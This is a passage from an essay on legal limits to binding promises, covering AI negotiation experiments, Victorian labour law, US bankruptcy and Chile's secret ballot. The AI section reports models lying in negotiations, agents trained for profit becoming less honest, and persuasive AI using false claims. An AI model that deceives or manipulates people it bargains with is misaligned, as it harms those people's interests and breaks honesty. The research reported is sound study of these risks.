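A risk of mistakes does not by itself justify a ban. Independent advice, a cooling-off period or a judge's approval might catch most mistakes with fewer drawbacks, and American law already uses such checks when debtors reaffirm a debt. Courts also should not void contracts merely because one side is stronger. Basu points out that the rich would then refuse to contract with the poor, who would lose access to loans and much else. The protections largely avoid this problem because they rule out only a few known kinds of promise, whoever the parties are. A firm can tell in advance which promises a court will not enforce, and can still offer a person other terms.

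### Who bears the cost of mandatory rules

Schwartz and Sepe (2026), in *Deregulating Contracts*, argue that mandatory rules are unfair to weak parties. American law lets businesses decide what to trade but restricts what they can agree about remedies, interpretation and later changes. Well-resourced firms waste money avoiding many of these restrictions by rewriting a forbidden remedy as an ordinary term of the trade, such as a price or a quantity. Weak and occasional contractors lack the money and knowledge to do this, so the rules still bind them.

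Schwartz and Sepe open with a dispute between two firms. Carborundum agreed to send Lake River at least 22,500 tons of a mineral for bagging over three years, and to pay for any shortfall. Lake River had to install an $89,000 bagging system. Carborundum sent only 12,000 tons, and Lake River claimed $241,000 for the rest. Judge Richard Posner reluctantly refused to enforce the clause, because it would have given Lake River more than it would have earned from full performance. Schwartz and Sepe think he misunderstood a common and sensible way of sharing risk. They argue that if a judge as expert as Posner can get this wrong, courts should leave such terms to the parties.

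Their case is for experienced commercial parties, who make many contracts and learn from the results, but a person may sell ten years of her labour only once. Still, their complaint about fairness has force in lending, where the bankruptcy rules most disadvantage people who have only future wages to pledge. It has less force against the ban on servitude, because an employer cannot obtain compelled labour by calling it something else as long as courts judge a rule by its natural effect, as Hughes did in *Bailey*.

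### What a more capable AI would change

The argument from mistakes and manipulation grows stronger as the other side becomes more skilled. An AI agent that deals with thousands of people can learn which offers they accept, while each person may sign only one or two long contracts in a lifetime. The current size of the gap in bargaining skill has to be measured separately.

Genicot's argument depends more on the lender's ability to commit to an offer than on bargaining skill. A human landlord may be tempted to withdraw a generous offer once a villager has defaulted and has nowhere else to go. A firm that could set its AI agents to keep to published terms would not have this problem, and could drive out other lenders more reliably. The agents' greater credibility would therefore strengthen her argument even if they bargained no better than people.

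Better AI could weaken the signalling argument. A lender whose software predicts default accurately does not need a bond to tell safe borrowers from risky ones, and Aghion and Hermalin's result does not apply to a firm with enough bargaining power to dictate its terms. Close monitoring would also weaken Müller and Schmitz's argument, because an employer that can observe effort can pay for it directly.

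Competition among borrowers and Basu's argument could both apply even if equally skilled delegates negotiated every contract, because the harm comes from the number of people who sign. AI agents could raise that number quickly by offering the same contract to everyone at once.

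## Do AI systems already out-bargain people?

An AI system has beaten trained business students at haggling over a single price, but the students did about as well as the AI when several terms were open to negotiation. AI has also beaten champion debaters at text-based persuasion, which is only part of bargaining. The systems in these experiments were large language models, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and developers have since released stronger ones.

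A bargainer can do well through skill or power. Skill means getting more out of a given position by working out what the other side will accept, holding out for it, or talking them into it. Power means starting from a better position, for example by having a better outside option, being able to commit more firmly, or being able to deal with thousands of people at once.

In the example of the $450,000 offer, the woman needs at least $400,000, and her work is worth $500,000 to the firm. If the firm's AI agent is skilled enough to take 60% of the surplus, she gets $440,000 instead of $450,000. If the agent haggles no better than she does, but the firm can hire someone just as good for $420,000, the firm won't pay her more than that. Only $20,000 of surplus is left, and an even split gives her $410,000. The firm's outside option therefore costs her $40,000, four times as much as the agent's haggling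 skill would.

Most experiments fix each side's position in advance, so they measure skill. The fear that AI will exploit people concerns both.

### People against AI in the same negotiation

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, had students on MBA negotiation courses bargain by text with OpenAI's GPT-5. In one task, the students were selling a property and GPT-5 was buying it. Each side knew its own outside option but not the other's, and they had up to six rounds of messages to agree on a price. Over 68 sessions, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the surplus on average and the students 39.7%. In half the sessions, GPT-5 had extra software that tracked the negotiation and planned each round, but it also took the larger share overall in the sessions without that software.

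Part of that gap may come from the roles, because the students were always the sellers. If buyers have an advantage in this case, a human buyer might also have taken more than half, but the study included no sessions in which two students bargained over the same property.

The other task was a hiring negotiation over several terms, with the students randomly assigned to play recruiter or candidate. They took 53.8% of the surplus over 40 sessions, a lead small enough to be due to chance. They had just received coaching on negotiations of this kind, while GPT-5 had the extra software throughout.

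The two tasks call for different abilities. When only the price is negotiable, any gain for one side is a loss for the other. When there are several terms, a candidate who cares most about location can accept a lower salary in exchange for the right location from an employer who cares most about cost, and both gain. GPT-5 was good at finding such trades when it negotiated with a copy of itself. In a similar hiring case, pairs of GPT-5 agents reached 96% of the largest possible surplus, compared with 87% for pairs of students. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 80%, or 90% with the extra software.

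In a laboratory experiment in Osaka, the AI opponent was much gentler. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 people divide 100 points, some with each other and some with OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The first player makes an offer, the second can refuse it and make a counteroffer, and the first can refuse that and make a final offer. Each delay reduces the value of the first player's points by 40% and the second player's by 60%.

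If both players care only about points, the first can demand all 100 at the end, so he will refuse any counteroffer below 60. That leaves the second player at most 40, which the delay makes worth only 16 to her. The first player can therefore open by offering her 16 and keeping 84. GPT-5.4 instead opened with an offer of 40 in 253 of 260 rounds.

It is hard to say whether the model bargained weakly or sensibly. When nobody received its earnings, people accepted about 86% of its opening offers, which earned it about 52 points a round, not counting later offers. Demanding 84 points would have earned more only if over about 60% of people had accepted, and hardly anyone in the experiment made that demand.

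Fu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Chen and Huang in which human retailers negotiated with AI suppliers. The results mostly resembled those of negotiations between people. The AI suppliers got higher wholesale prices only when the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange nothing but formal offers.

### Evidence of weak strategy

Several other studies suggest that language models are poor strategists. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, gave 216 people and two models from 2024 the same game, in which three players traded coloured chips that each of them valued differently. In the medium-difficulty version, groups of people reached 59% of the largest possible total surplus and groups of AI agents reached 62%. A program written for the game updated its estimate of what the other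 players wanted each time they accepted or refused a trade. It did better than both, reaching 74–80% across the versions.

People and AI never played each other in this study, so its results don't show who would have won. GPT-4o, the stronger of the two language models, made cautious offers that left a lot for the other players. This approach works well in a group where everyone does it, but a tougher opponent might simply take the concessions.

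*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared four small OpenAI models with earlier data on people negotiating the price of a house. The seller would accept $225,000 or more, and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. Pairs of people typically settled at $230,000, halfway between. Two of the models, each bargaining with a copy of itself, typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole surplus.

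The researchers then told the models that one side had either a strong outside option and plenty of time, or a weak outside option and a deadline. The models mostly lacked the skill to use an advantage or adjust to a disadvantage. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and when GPT-4o-mini had full details of the house, it typically settled at $225,000 whichever side had the advantage.

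Information about the other side's priorities doesn't necessarily help a model either. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had AI agents negotiate a car sale with ten terms. When the seller received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, it correctly identified them in its reasoning, but the buyer ended up better off and the seller worse off. The seller tended to give the buyer what it wanted without getting enough in return.

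Newer models have shown a similar weakness. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on sales of cheap groceries. In some trials the seller knew the buyer's limit, while the buyer knew only the range in which the seller's limit lay. In theory, this should favour the seller. But when Claude Opus 4.7 played both sides, the buyer took 69% of the surplus and the seller 28%, with the rest lost to failed deals. The informed sellers made misleading claims about their own limits, but still moved towards the buyer's low opening bids.

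### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because the trading game and the house sale used old or small models. Age can't explain all of the disagreement, because GPT-5.5 is newer than the model that beat the students.

The studies also use different benchmarks. The grocery trials compare AI with game theory, while PieArena compares it with people. A model can fall well short of the theory and still beat a person who falls further short. In addition, most of the evidence of weak strategy comes from AI bargaining with AI, where both agents may give too much away.

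Instructions also matter. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of 9,840 negotiations between AI agents, found that the strongest influence on how the two sides split the surplus was how patient the prompt told an agent to be. In standard bargaining theory, the side that loses less by waiting gets more. A person with rent due on Friday cannot decide to be patient, but a firm can tell its agent to act as though the firm loses nothing by waiting, whether or not that is true. The study also found that patience had a drawback, because slow agreements wasted between 21% and 34% of the achievable surplus, and that the best setting depended on the model and its role.

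Training may matter most for the question of exploitation. Miceli-Barone and colleagues also trained agents with rewards for getting better deals, which made them stronger bargainers but less honest. When the researchers trained buyers and sellers together, the agents bargained aggressively, which favoured the sellers and reduced the total gain from trade. The weak strategy of off-the-shelf models is therefore only slightly reassuring, because a firm that sells through AI agents has every reason to train them for profit.

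Zhu and colleagues found that lying was linked to success even in models without such training. When different models negotiated with each other, a model's share was about 1.9 percentage points larger for each standard deviation by which its lie rate exceeded its opponent's. The effect is small next to GPT-5's 20-point lead over the students, and a correlation between models does not prove that the lies caused the gains. Lying was often more common when only a price was at stake. Claude Sonnet 4.5's lie rate was 23% in negotiations over several terms and 50% in price haggling, according to AI judges whose ratings were checked against human ones. With only a price to discuss, most arguments rest on claims about costs or rival offers that the other side cannot check.

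### Persuasion

The evidence of an AI advantage is strongest for persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the first, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 8.2 points more than ordinary members of the public.

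The advantage seems to come from speed and volume. The AI replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the AI had to write at human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. It made about 37 checkable claims in an average conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. False claims persuaded people about as well as true ones, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

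In the last experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser from a firm that had worked for the charity. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21p and the fundraisers by 7p.

These effects faded. Five to ten months after the policy discussions, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, its effect on a new decision to give was undetectable. The fading may make matters worse for contracts, because a person can still be bound after the persuasion has worn off. A woman who lets an AI agent talk her into a ten-year job may regret it within months, and the right to quit lets her act on that regret.

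Hackenburg and colleagues caution that experienced salespeople and negotiators might do better than the people they tested. People also lose nothing by changing their minds about a policy, and very little by giving away part of a £1 bonus. They may be much harder to persuade when ten years of work are at stake, though they may also have more reason to listen to someone offering $450,000.

### How people treat an AI opponent

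People bargain differently when they think the other side is a machine, which partly offsets the machine's advantages. In the Osaka experiment, those who made the opening offer gave other people 41.7 points on average but gave GPT-5.4 only 38.2. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) isolated the effect of the label in a larger experiment. In it, 2,234 people divided points in groups of three, where any two players could make a deal without the third. The screen labelled some players as AI, although all were human. In mixed groups, players with the AI label earned about 18% less per round than the others. The gap remained when the instructions said that the AI was acting for a person, so people who use an AI delegate may face the same disadvantage.

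People seem more willing to accept low offers from an AI when another person might benefit. In Osaka, participants accepted 86% of GPT-5.4's offers of less than half when its earnings went to nobody, and nearly 98% when those earnings might determine another participant's pay. An AI agent that bargains for a small shop might therefore benefit from mentioning the shop's owner.

How an AI is described can also change how people bid. *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation* (Ferraz and Houf, 2026) studied 1,395 people in an auction where both bidders pay their final bids but only the higher bidder wins the prize. Telling people that they might face an AI trained to play optimally lowered the typical final price by 8.8% of the prize's value, regardless of whom they actually faced. Holding back is often wise in such an auction, because the bidding can rise above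 what the prize is worth. But in an ordinary negotiation, a person who holds back because the opponent sounds formidable may give away surplus needlessly. Firms usually choose how to describe their agents, so they could use this effect deliberately.

### Power and the bargains nobody has tested

Even a much more skilled bargainer can do only limited damage to a person who can leave. If the firm's agent won every argument about hours and duties in the $45,000-a-year version of the woman's job, she would still quit before losing more than $5,000 a year. The protections limit how much she can lose, though they do little to improve her negotiating.

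The experiments show little about bargaining power. Nearly all of them assign the outside options, and none gives an AI agent a proven way to commit itself when bargaining with a person. They also can't reproduce the scale at which a firm could use AI. The professional canvassers in the persuasion study had each held about 10,000 conversations over their careers, while a firm could run that many AI conversations in a day and keep whatever wording worked best. Firms have so far used AI negotiators cautiously. *Brave new procurement deals* (Herold, Heller and colleagues, 2025) reports that purchasing departments were using them for non-critical items.

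Laboratory negotiations also remove one of the main ways a person can be harmed. In PieArena, each student received instructions that gave the exact value of walking away, so a student who paid attention could always avoid a deal that left her worse off. In real life, the woman has to estimate what she could earn elsewhere over ten years and how she will feel about the job in year six. A persuasive agent could influence those estimates. Researchers have tested how well AI haggles with people who know their outside options, and how well it persuades people who have almost nothing to lose. These experiments did not combine haggling and persuasion with high stakes.

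No experiment has tested a bargain in which a person could pledge her liberty or lifelong income to an AI opponent. An ethics committee would be very unlikely to approve such an experiment, and no court would enforce the pledge. Researchers could feasibly run a much smaller version in which they let some participants pledge their earnings from later rounds to an AI agent, forbid others to do so, and compare what the two groups take home.

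## What happened when the law changed how firmly workers and debtors could be bound?

Governments have changed how firmly workers and debtors can bind themselves, and these changes can partly substitute for the missing experiment. British employers could have workers jailed for leaving a job early until Parliament ended the practice in 1875. In 2005, the US Congress made bankruptcy harder to obtain. If limits on self-binding improve people's bargaining position, British workers should have got better pay or conditions once they could leave without risking prison. If the limits mainly take away useful promises, workers should have lost the long contracts that some of them wanted, and American borrowers should have got cheaper credit after 2005. Both predictions came true to some extent, so the size of the effects matters a lot.

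### Prison for leaving a job

From 1351, English law punished workers who left their masters. By the nineteenth century, statutes known as Master and Servant law covered most manual workers. Under the 1823 Act, a magistrate could send a worker who broke a contract to hard labour for up to three months, while an employer who did so faced only a civil claim. A spoken agreement could bind a worker for up to a year.

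Naidu and Yuchtman (2011), in *Coercive Contract Enforcement*, counted more than 10,000 prosecutions a year between 1858 and 1875. In 1875 there were 14,353, compared with 11,986 prosecutions for thefts of less than five shillings. An employer had to appear in court only once and paid at most 40 shillings in fees. One historian collected success rates from seven sources, and employers won at least 70% of their cases in all of them.

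In their web appendix, Naidu and Yuchtman report that about 10% of these cases ended in imprisonment or whipping and about 20% in a fine. Most of the others ended with the worker going back to his job or with another fairly light outcome. Employers generally wanted the worker back, and the threat of prison was often enough to make him return.

*Suffrage and the Terms of Labor* (Steinfeld, 2009) describes Clarke, a skilled cutlery worker who signed a two-year contract in June 1865. Most other cutlery firms in Sheffield then raised wages, but Clarke's employer, Unwin, refused, and Clarke left in November. The magistrates told him to return at the old rate or go to prison. He chose prison and served 21 days at hard labour, but when he went to collect his tools, Unwin insisted he still had to work out the contract. Unwin prosecuted him again, and a higher court ruled that Clarke could be imprisoned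 a second time. He gave in and went back to work at the old wage.

Parliament softened the law in 1867 by making fines the usual penalty, but magistrates could still order people back to work. In 1871 Cutler, who made fire irons, signed on for five years. He left and paid his employers £11 8s in compensation, then spent three months in prison for disobeying an order to return. When he still stayed away, magistrates ordered him to pay another £11 14s. In 1874, the judges hearing his appeal held that neither the first payment nor the order to return had ended the contract. By contrast, the woman with the $450,000 offer can leave her job for good and face only a claim for money.

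### Prosecutions when labour was scarce

Clarke's case suggests that employers used the law to avoid paying the market wage. The national figures fit that explanation. Steinfeld reports that prosecutions rose from 8,670 in 1870 to 17,082 in 1872, when unemployment among skilled workers had fallen to 0.9%.

Naidu and Yuchtman's model gives a simple condition for when it pays to prosecute. Suppose that a prosecution costs the employer *c* and succeeds with probability *q*. If it succeeds, he keeps the worker at the contract wage instead of hiring someone else at the market wage. He therefore prosecutes when

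market wage − contract wage > *c* / *q*.

If a prosecution costs £1 and succeeds three times in four, an employer gains from prosecuting only when the market wage exceeds the contract wage by more than about £1.33. In a slump the market wage falls, so workers have little reason to leave and employers have little reason to prosecute them.

To test this, Naidu and Yuchtman used the prices of coal, pig iron and cotton cloth (relative to raw cotton). Changes in these prices could make labour scarce in some places, and no single employer controlled them. When coal prices rose, mines wanted more workers, so prosecutions should have risen in coal districts compared with other places. They followed 219 districts in England and Wales from year to year, allowing for lasting differences between districts and for changes that affected the whole country. A 25% price rise led to nearly 7 more prosecutions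 a year in a coal district, 16 more in an iron district and about 10 more where textile jobs were most common. The average district had 48 a year. Prosecutions for vagrancy and begging, which the police brought, did not respond to the same prices, so a general increase in law enforcement is an unlikely explanation.

A later re-test by Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024), *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, reproduced all the study's regression tables, but the results held in only half of its additional checks. The link between prices and prosecutions was sensitive to comparing these cases with other kinds of prosecution, and to allowing each region its own good and bad years. Employers very probably did prosecute more when labour was scarce, since the national figures and the testimony of the time both support this, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

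Employers also used the law against strikers. *Contracting Coercion?* (Peck 2003), a review of an earlier book by Steinfeld, cites research on coal districts in which 38% of prosecutions were for unlawful strikes. Naidu and Yuchtman read several hundred case descriptions from 60 districts and found few about strikes. In the median district, about 70% of cases were against workers for leaving their jobs early. Both findings may be right, because one covers only coal districts. The difference affects how to interpret what followed, because a law that helps employers break strikes weakens workers even if each is happy with his own contract.

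### Wages after 1875

Employers fought to keep these powers, which suggests the powers were valuable to them. According to Steinfeld, trade unionists campaigned against the law for almost 15 years. A Parliament elected when few workers could vote passed the weak reform of 1867. In the same year, the Second Reform Act nearly doubled the electorate, from about 1.3 million to about 2.4 million. Both main parties then competed for working-class votes, and in 1875 Parliament abolished the criminal penalties for leaving.

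If repeal improved workers' bargaining position, wages should have risen most where employers had prosecuted most. Naidu and Yuchtman compared 52 counties between 1851 and 1905 and found that they did. Where the prosecution rate had been 70% higher, wages rose about 1.5% more after repeal, or about 1% more after adjusting for other differences between the counties. When they also accounted for the previous year's wages, most of their estimates were smaller, around 0.2% to 0.35%, though part of each year's rise would carry over into the next.

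These figures probably leave out part of the effect, because they only compare counties with each other and so miss any rise in wages that repeal caused everywhere. A worker in a county with few prosecutions could also go to prison for leaving, and may have stayed for that reason. Steinfeld quotes a magistrate, himself an employer, who said he had prosecuted few workers because "the moral effect of having the power is often sufficient".

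However, some of the 1% rise in wages in those counties may have come from stronger unions rather than the right to leave. Parliament had fully legalised trade unions in 1871, and in 1875 it also changed the law on what strikers could do. Naidu and Yuchtman allowed for membership of one large engineering union, but they could not measure everything that unions gained.

The clearest sign that bargaining power shifted is that wages began to respond to demand. Before repeal, a rise in the price of coal had no measurable effect on wages in coal counties relative to wages elsewhere. Afterwards, a 10% rise increased them by about 1%. The results for iron were similar, but only after the researchers allowed for the growth of the steel industry. Once they accounted for wages responding to demand, they found no separate wage rise in the counties with many prosecutions. Workers seem to have gained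 mainly because they could take a better offer in a good year, or get a raise by threatening to, as Clarke had tried to do.

### Workers who wanted long contracts

Wages that rise faster in good years also fall faster in bad ones. Naidu and Yuchtman think many workers had accepted lower pay in return for steadier pay. Suppose a miner can earn £60 in a good year and £40 in a bad one, and the two are equally likely. He might prefer a contract that pays £48 every year, although it pays £2 less on average. The mine owner can offer this insurance only if the miner can credibly promise to stay in good years, when he could earn £12 more elsewhere. A miner who cannot make that promise is in much the same position as the woman who wanted her $450,000 in advance.

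Some workers asked for long contracts. In an 1844 dispute, coal owners replaced a yearly contract with a monthly one, and the miners proposed six months instead. Durham miners asked for yearly contracts again in 1854, during a boom, which was a good time to fix a year's wage. Witnesses told a parliamentary inquiry that the men at one ironworks disliked that they could be dismissed at any time. But potters complained in the mid-1860s, when trade was also good, that employers were pressing yearly contracts on them to stop them from raising their price. Whether a long contract helped or harmed a worker depended on the wage it fixed and who had asked for it.

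The insurance was worth having only if employers kept paying in bad years. Naidu and Yuchtman believe they generally did, pointing to a tradition of paternalism in coal, iron and textiles. They also note that workers brought only about 3% of the cases in an official report, and that nearly all of those ended with the employer keeping his side of the contract. Peck, following Steinfeld's book, says instead that judges became increasingly reluctant to make employers provide work when trade was slack, so an employer could hold a worker to a long contract without having to give him work. Workers may have brought few cases because they saw little point in it, so the small number does not settle whether employers kept paying.

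Workers campaigned against penalties they could have avoided by refusing long contracts. Naidu and Yuchtman argue that workers did so because unions and friendly societies offered some of the same insurance as long contracts by the 1870s, and because the penalties made it harder for them to act together. A worker who signed a long contract considered its effect on him but not how it weakened other workers' strikes. This is a historical case of the problem Basu described, in which many individually sensible contracts leave the signers worse off as a group.

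Workers did lose something through repeal. Long binding contracts became rarer after 1875, and more jobs could be ended by either side at very short notice. A miner who preferred the steady £48 could no longer make the promise needed to get it.

### Peonage in Florida

In the United States, workers often had a legal right to leave that they could not use in practice. The U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Pollock v. Williams* describes how Florida's legislature kept restoring a law much like the one under which Alabama had convicted Bailey. Florida first passed the law in 1907. After the *Bailey* ruling in 1911, legislators dropped the clause that treated quitting as evidence of fraud, but they put it back in 1919. They re-enacted the law in 1941 and again in 1943, a year after the Court struck down a very similar law in Georgia.

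A right to leave does little for a worker's bargaining position if he does not know he has it. The labourer Pollock was fined $100 for failing to work off a $5 advance, with 60 days in jail if he could not pay. He had no lawyer, and he said in his petition that he had pleaded guilty because he thought it was a crime to owe money to an employer he had left.

In *Pollock*, Justice Jackson argued that the right to change employers is a worker's defence against bad treatment, which includes more than low wages. Drawing on his opinion, Pope (2010), in *Contract, Race, and Freedom of Labor in the Constitutional Law*, proposes that courts protect a labour right when workers need it to have the "power below", and employers the "incentive above", to prevent harsh or unhealthy conditions. The British wage study cannot test whether the freedom to leave improves conditions, because it has no data on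 hours, safety or treatment. The evidence on conditions consists of individual cases and the argument that being able to leave protects workers, although a stronger bargainer might do most of its damage through conditions, after the worker has signed.

### How discharge helps debtors

The bankruptcy discharge resembles an insurance policy that every borrower has to buy. Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of $1,000 to 100 people and needs to collect $105,000 to cover its costs. Five of the borrowers lose their jobs. If bankruptcy frees those five from paying anything, the other 95 have to repay about $1,105 each. If the lender could pursue the five for years and collect half of what they owed, it would need to charge each borrower only about $1,077. The discharge costs each of the 95 about $28 and saves each of the five about $538. It costs more if it also leads people to borrow carelessly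 or stop paying when they could have continued.

The best evidence of the benefit comes from chapter 13 bankruptcy, in which debtors keep most of their property and repay part of their debts under a court-supervised plan. Dobbie and Song (2015), in *Debt Relief and Debtor Outcomes*, matched 500,000 bankruptcy filings to tax and foreclosure records. The courts in the study assigned cases to judges at random, and some judges dismissed more cases than others, so similar people got different results by luck. Comparing them avoids the problem that people who get protection may differ from those who don't.

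Bankruptcy protection raised annual earnings by $5,562, lowered the chance of dying within five years by 1.2 percentage points, and lowered the chance of losing a home to foreclosure by 19.1 percentage points. Part of the effect on earnings may arise because creditors can take some of an unprotected debtor's wages, which gives the debtor less reason to work, or at least to hold a job that creditors can trace. Most of the difference arose because people whose cases were dismissed did worse afterwards, not because protected people did better than before. This fits the idea that the discharge limits a person's losses but doesn't by itself make anyone more prosperous.

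The method measures the effect only on people who were already in serious trouble and whose result depended on which judge they got. It cannot show what all borrowers pay for the protection through higher interest rates.

A change in mortgage law gives a more direct test of firmer binding. Until 1993, judges in some bankruptcy courts could cancel the part of a mortgage that exceeded the value of the house. Someone who owed $120,000 on a house worth $100,000 could have $20,000 of the debt canceled. The Supreme Court then ended this practice, which made a mortgage a firmer promise. *The Effect of Principal Reduction on Household Distress* (Cespedes, Parra and Sialm, 2023) also used the random assignment of judges. In courts that had allowed these reductions, a successful filing cut the chance of foreclosure within three years by 27 percentage points. After the ruling, the benefits fell by more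 than half.

Not everyone who files for bankruptcy gets its protection. According to *Explaining Racial Disparities*, a study of bankruptcy outcomes, courts dismiss the chapter 13 cases of Black filers 21 percentage points more often than those of white filers, and 11 points more often when the cases are otherwise similar. The gap nearly disappears when the trustee, the official who administers the case, is not white. In chapter 7 the gap is 3 points, or 0.6 points for otherwise similar cases. A protection that depends on an official's approval may therefore fail some of the people who need it most.

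### What borrowers pay for it

The discharge also makes borrowing harder for some people who never go bankrupt. Gropp, Scholz and White (1997), in *Personal Bankruptcy and Credit Supply and Demand*, used a 1983 national survey of household finances to compare American states that let bankrupt people keep different amounts of property. In the more generous states, households with few assets were less likely to get credit and had smaller debts than similar households elsewhere, and they seem to have paid higher interest on car loans. Households with many assets borrowed more. The rules therefore moved credit from poorer households to richer ones, although many people think such rules help the poor.

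This is a comparison between states at one point in time, and generous states may have differed in other ways that affected lending. It also concerns how much property a debtor can keep, which matters little to someone who owns almost nothing. It does not show that poorer households would be better off if they could waive the discharge itself. Still, the finding supports the complaint that protections can cut off credit to people who have little to offer except their future wages.

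The 2005 reform allows a better test, because it changed the law for the whole country at once. It required more paperwork and credit counselling, and it pushed some higher-income debtors out of chapter 7. Gross, Kluender and colleagues (2021), in *The Economic Consequences of Bankruptcy Reform*, compared borrowers with different credit scores. The reform reduced the risk of bankruptcy much more for some of these groups than for others, and interest rates fell most for those groups, as they should have if lenders passed on their savings. For each dollar that credit card lenders saved through fewer bankruptcies, borrowers paid about 60 to 75 cents less in interest.

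The same study also found that, after the reform, a person who went to hospital without insurance was 70% less likely to get relief through bankruptcy. Congress had presented the law as a measure against abuse, but it also kept many people who had been unlucky out of bankruptcy. Clattenburg, of the Public Citizen Litigation Group, cites a report by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that found a "sizeable group of individuals" too poor to pay for bankruptcy.

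Whether borrowers as a whole gained depends on how much they value the insurance. A small yearly saving on a credit card may be a bad exchange for losing protection against a hospital bill that could take a decade to pay, though it may be a good one for someone with a secure job and good health insurance. Still, the fall in interest rates is strong evidence that limits on self-binding cost borrowers money.

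### Competition and the comparison with AI

Banks passed on 60 to 75 cents of each dollar they saved because they faced competition. In 2005, a bank that kept all its savings risked losing customers to one that charged less. A lender with few rivals would probably have kept more of the money, and its customers would have given up the insurance that bankruptcy provides for very little in return. Borrowers who deal with a dominant AI lender could be in that position if the law let them waive their right to a bankruptcy discharge.

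Naidu and Yuchtman's model leads to a similar conclusion about work. They calculated who would lose from the end of long contracts under two extreme assumptions, with an average market wage of £50 a year. If employers had been taking the whole gain from these contracts, repeal costs them about £11 a year per worker and workers lose nothing. If competition between employers had given workers the whole gain, only the workers lose, and each loses the equivalent of about £20 a year in steady income. These amounts are too large to take literally, because the market wage in the model can be anywhere between zero and twice the average. The model also leaves out any benefit that workers got from stronger unions or better treatment.

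The pattern in the example is more useful than the amounts. The better an employer is at taking the surplus, the less a worker loses when the law does not enforce her promise to stay. If one firm's AI agents could hold the woman in the example to the lowest offer she would accept, she would lose almost nothing from the ban on enforcing her ten-year contract. If several such firms were competing for her, most of the gain from a firmer promise would go to her, and she could lose a lot from the ban. A firm's skill at haggling therefore has less effect on her loss when she has other firms to turn to.

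Victorian employers and American banks were not much more intelligent than the people they dealt with. Clarke knew what other Sheffield firms were paying and what his contract was costing him. His employer's advantage came from the law and from magistrates, many of whom, as workers often complained, were employers themselves. Clarke had signed for only two years. If he had faced an AI agent able to talk him into ten, at a wage he would soon regret, his power to bind himself would have been far more dangerous to him than it was in 1865.

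## Does removing the power to promise stop coercion in practice?

The reforms of 1875 and 2005 changed bargains over work and credit, but neither tested Schelling's claim about threats, which implies that people face less coercion when they cannot give a threatener what he wants. Rules about votes and ransoms come closer to testing it. A secret ballot prevents a voter from proving how she voted, an Italian law froze the assets of kidnap victims' families, and some governments forbid public bodies to pay hackers. The secret ballot seems to have worked well in Chile. There is much less evidence that barring ransom payments deters attackers.

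### Votes in Chile

Under a secret ballot, a voter can promise to support one candidate, vote for another, and say she kept her word. Secrecy also protects voters who openly refuse to promise, since someone threatening them can't tell how they voted.

Until 1958, Chilean voters had no such protection. Each party printed its own ballots, so anyone who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist ballot. On large estates, permanent workers called *inquilinos* lived on the landlord's land, often for generations. Most were probably better off than they would have been as migrant labourers, so eviction was a serious threat.

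Baland and Robinson (2006), in *Land and Power*, explain why landlords controlled these votes when parties could have bought them directly. A landlord can't watch how hard each worker works, so he pays enough to make the job worth keeping. Fear of losing the job also makes the worker vote as the landlord tells him, at little extra cost to the landlord. A party can therefore buy votes more cheaply from the landlord than from independent farmers, whom it would have to pay in full for voting against their own views.

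A law of May 1958 introduced a single official ballot paper that listed every party. Baland and Robinson compared the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965 in 246 municipalities, looking at the vote for the right-wing parties that landowners traditionally backed:

| Municipalities | Right-wing share, 1957 | Right-wing share, 1965 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer inquilinos per voter than the median | 32.1% | 15.9% | 16.2 |
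| More inquilinos per voter than the median | 49.1% | 18.8% | 30.3 |

The right lost support everywhere, but it lost an extra 14.1 points where inquilinos were common, and this extra fall is the evidence of landlord control. A general change in rural opinion is a less likely explanation, because places with many other kinds of farm workers had not leaned right in 1957. By 1965, the link between inquilinos and right-wing votes had disappeared.

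The size of the effect is uncertain. When Baland and Robinson let each province follow its own trend, the estimates shrank, and some were too imprecise to rule out chance. The average number of votes in a municipality also rose from about 2,900 to about 7,200, so new voters may account for part of the change. The right's average share fell only from 41% to 35% in 1961, the first parliamentary election with the new ballot, and then halved by 1965. Workers may have needed time to trust the secrecy, but the Christian Democrats, a new party, were also winning over rural voters in those years. Still, landlords very probably did control votes, and Baland and Robinson estimated in a follow-up paper that this control had made up a quarter of the value of Chilean land.

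The landlords could see which ballot paper a worker took and could take away his home, so they had not needed a court to enforce a promised vote. The workers gained because the new ballot hid their votes, and they would have gained nothing if Chile had merely declared such promises unenforceable.

A nominally secret ballot may still reveal how someone voted. In France before 1913, ballot papers often differed slightly in thickness, colour or size, so officials could work out how a man had voted and tell his landlord or employer. Even when the ballot is properly secret, a vote buyer can see who goes to the polling station, so he can pay his supporters to turn out or his opponents to stay at home. There was little scope for this in Chile because registered voters had to vote. A vote buyer can also promise a village a road if its published result favours him. Baland and Robinson point out that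 an employer can still use the threat of dismissal to keep workers out of unions and demonstrations.

### Ransoms in Italy

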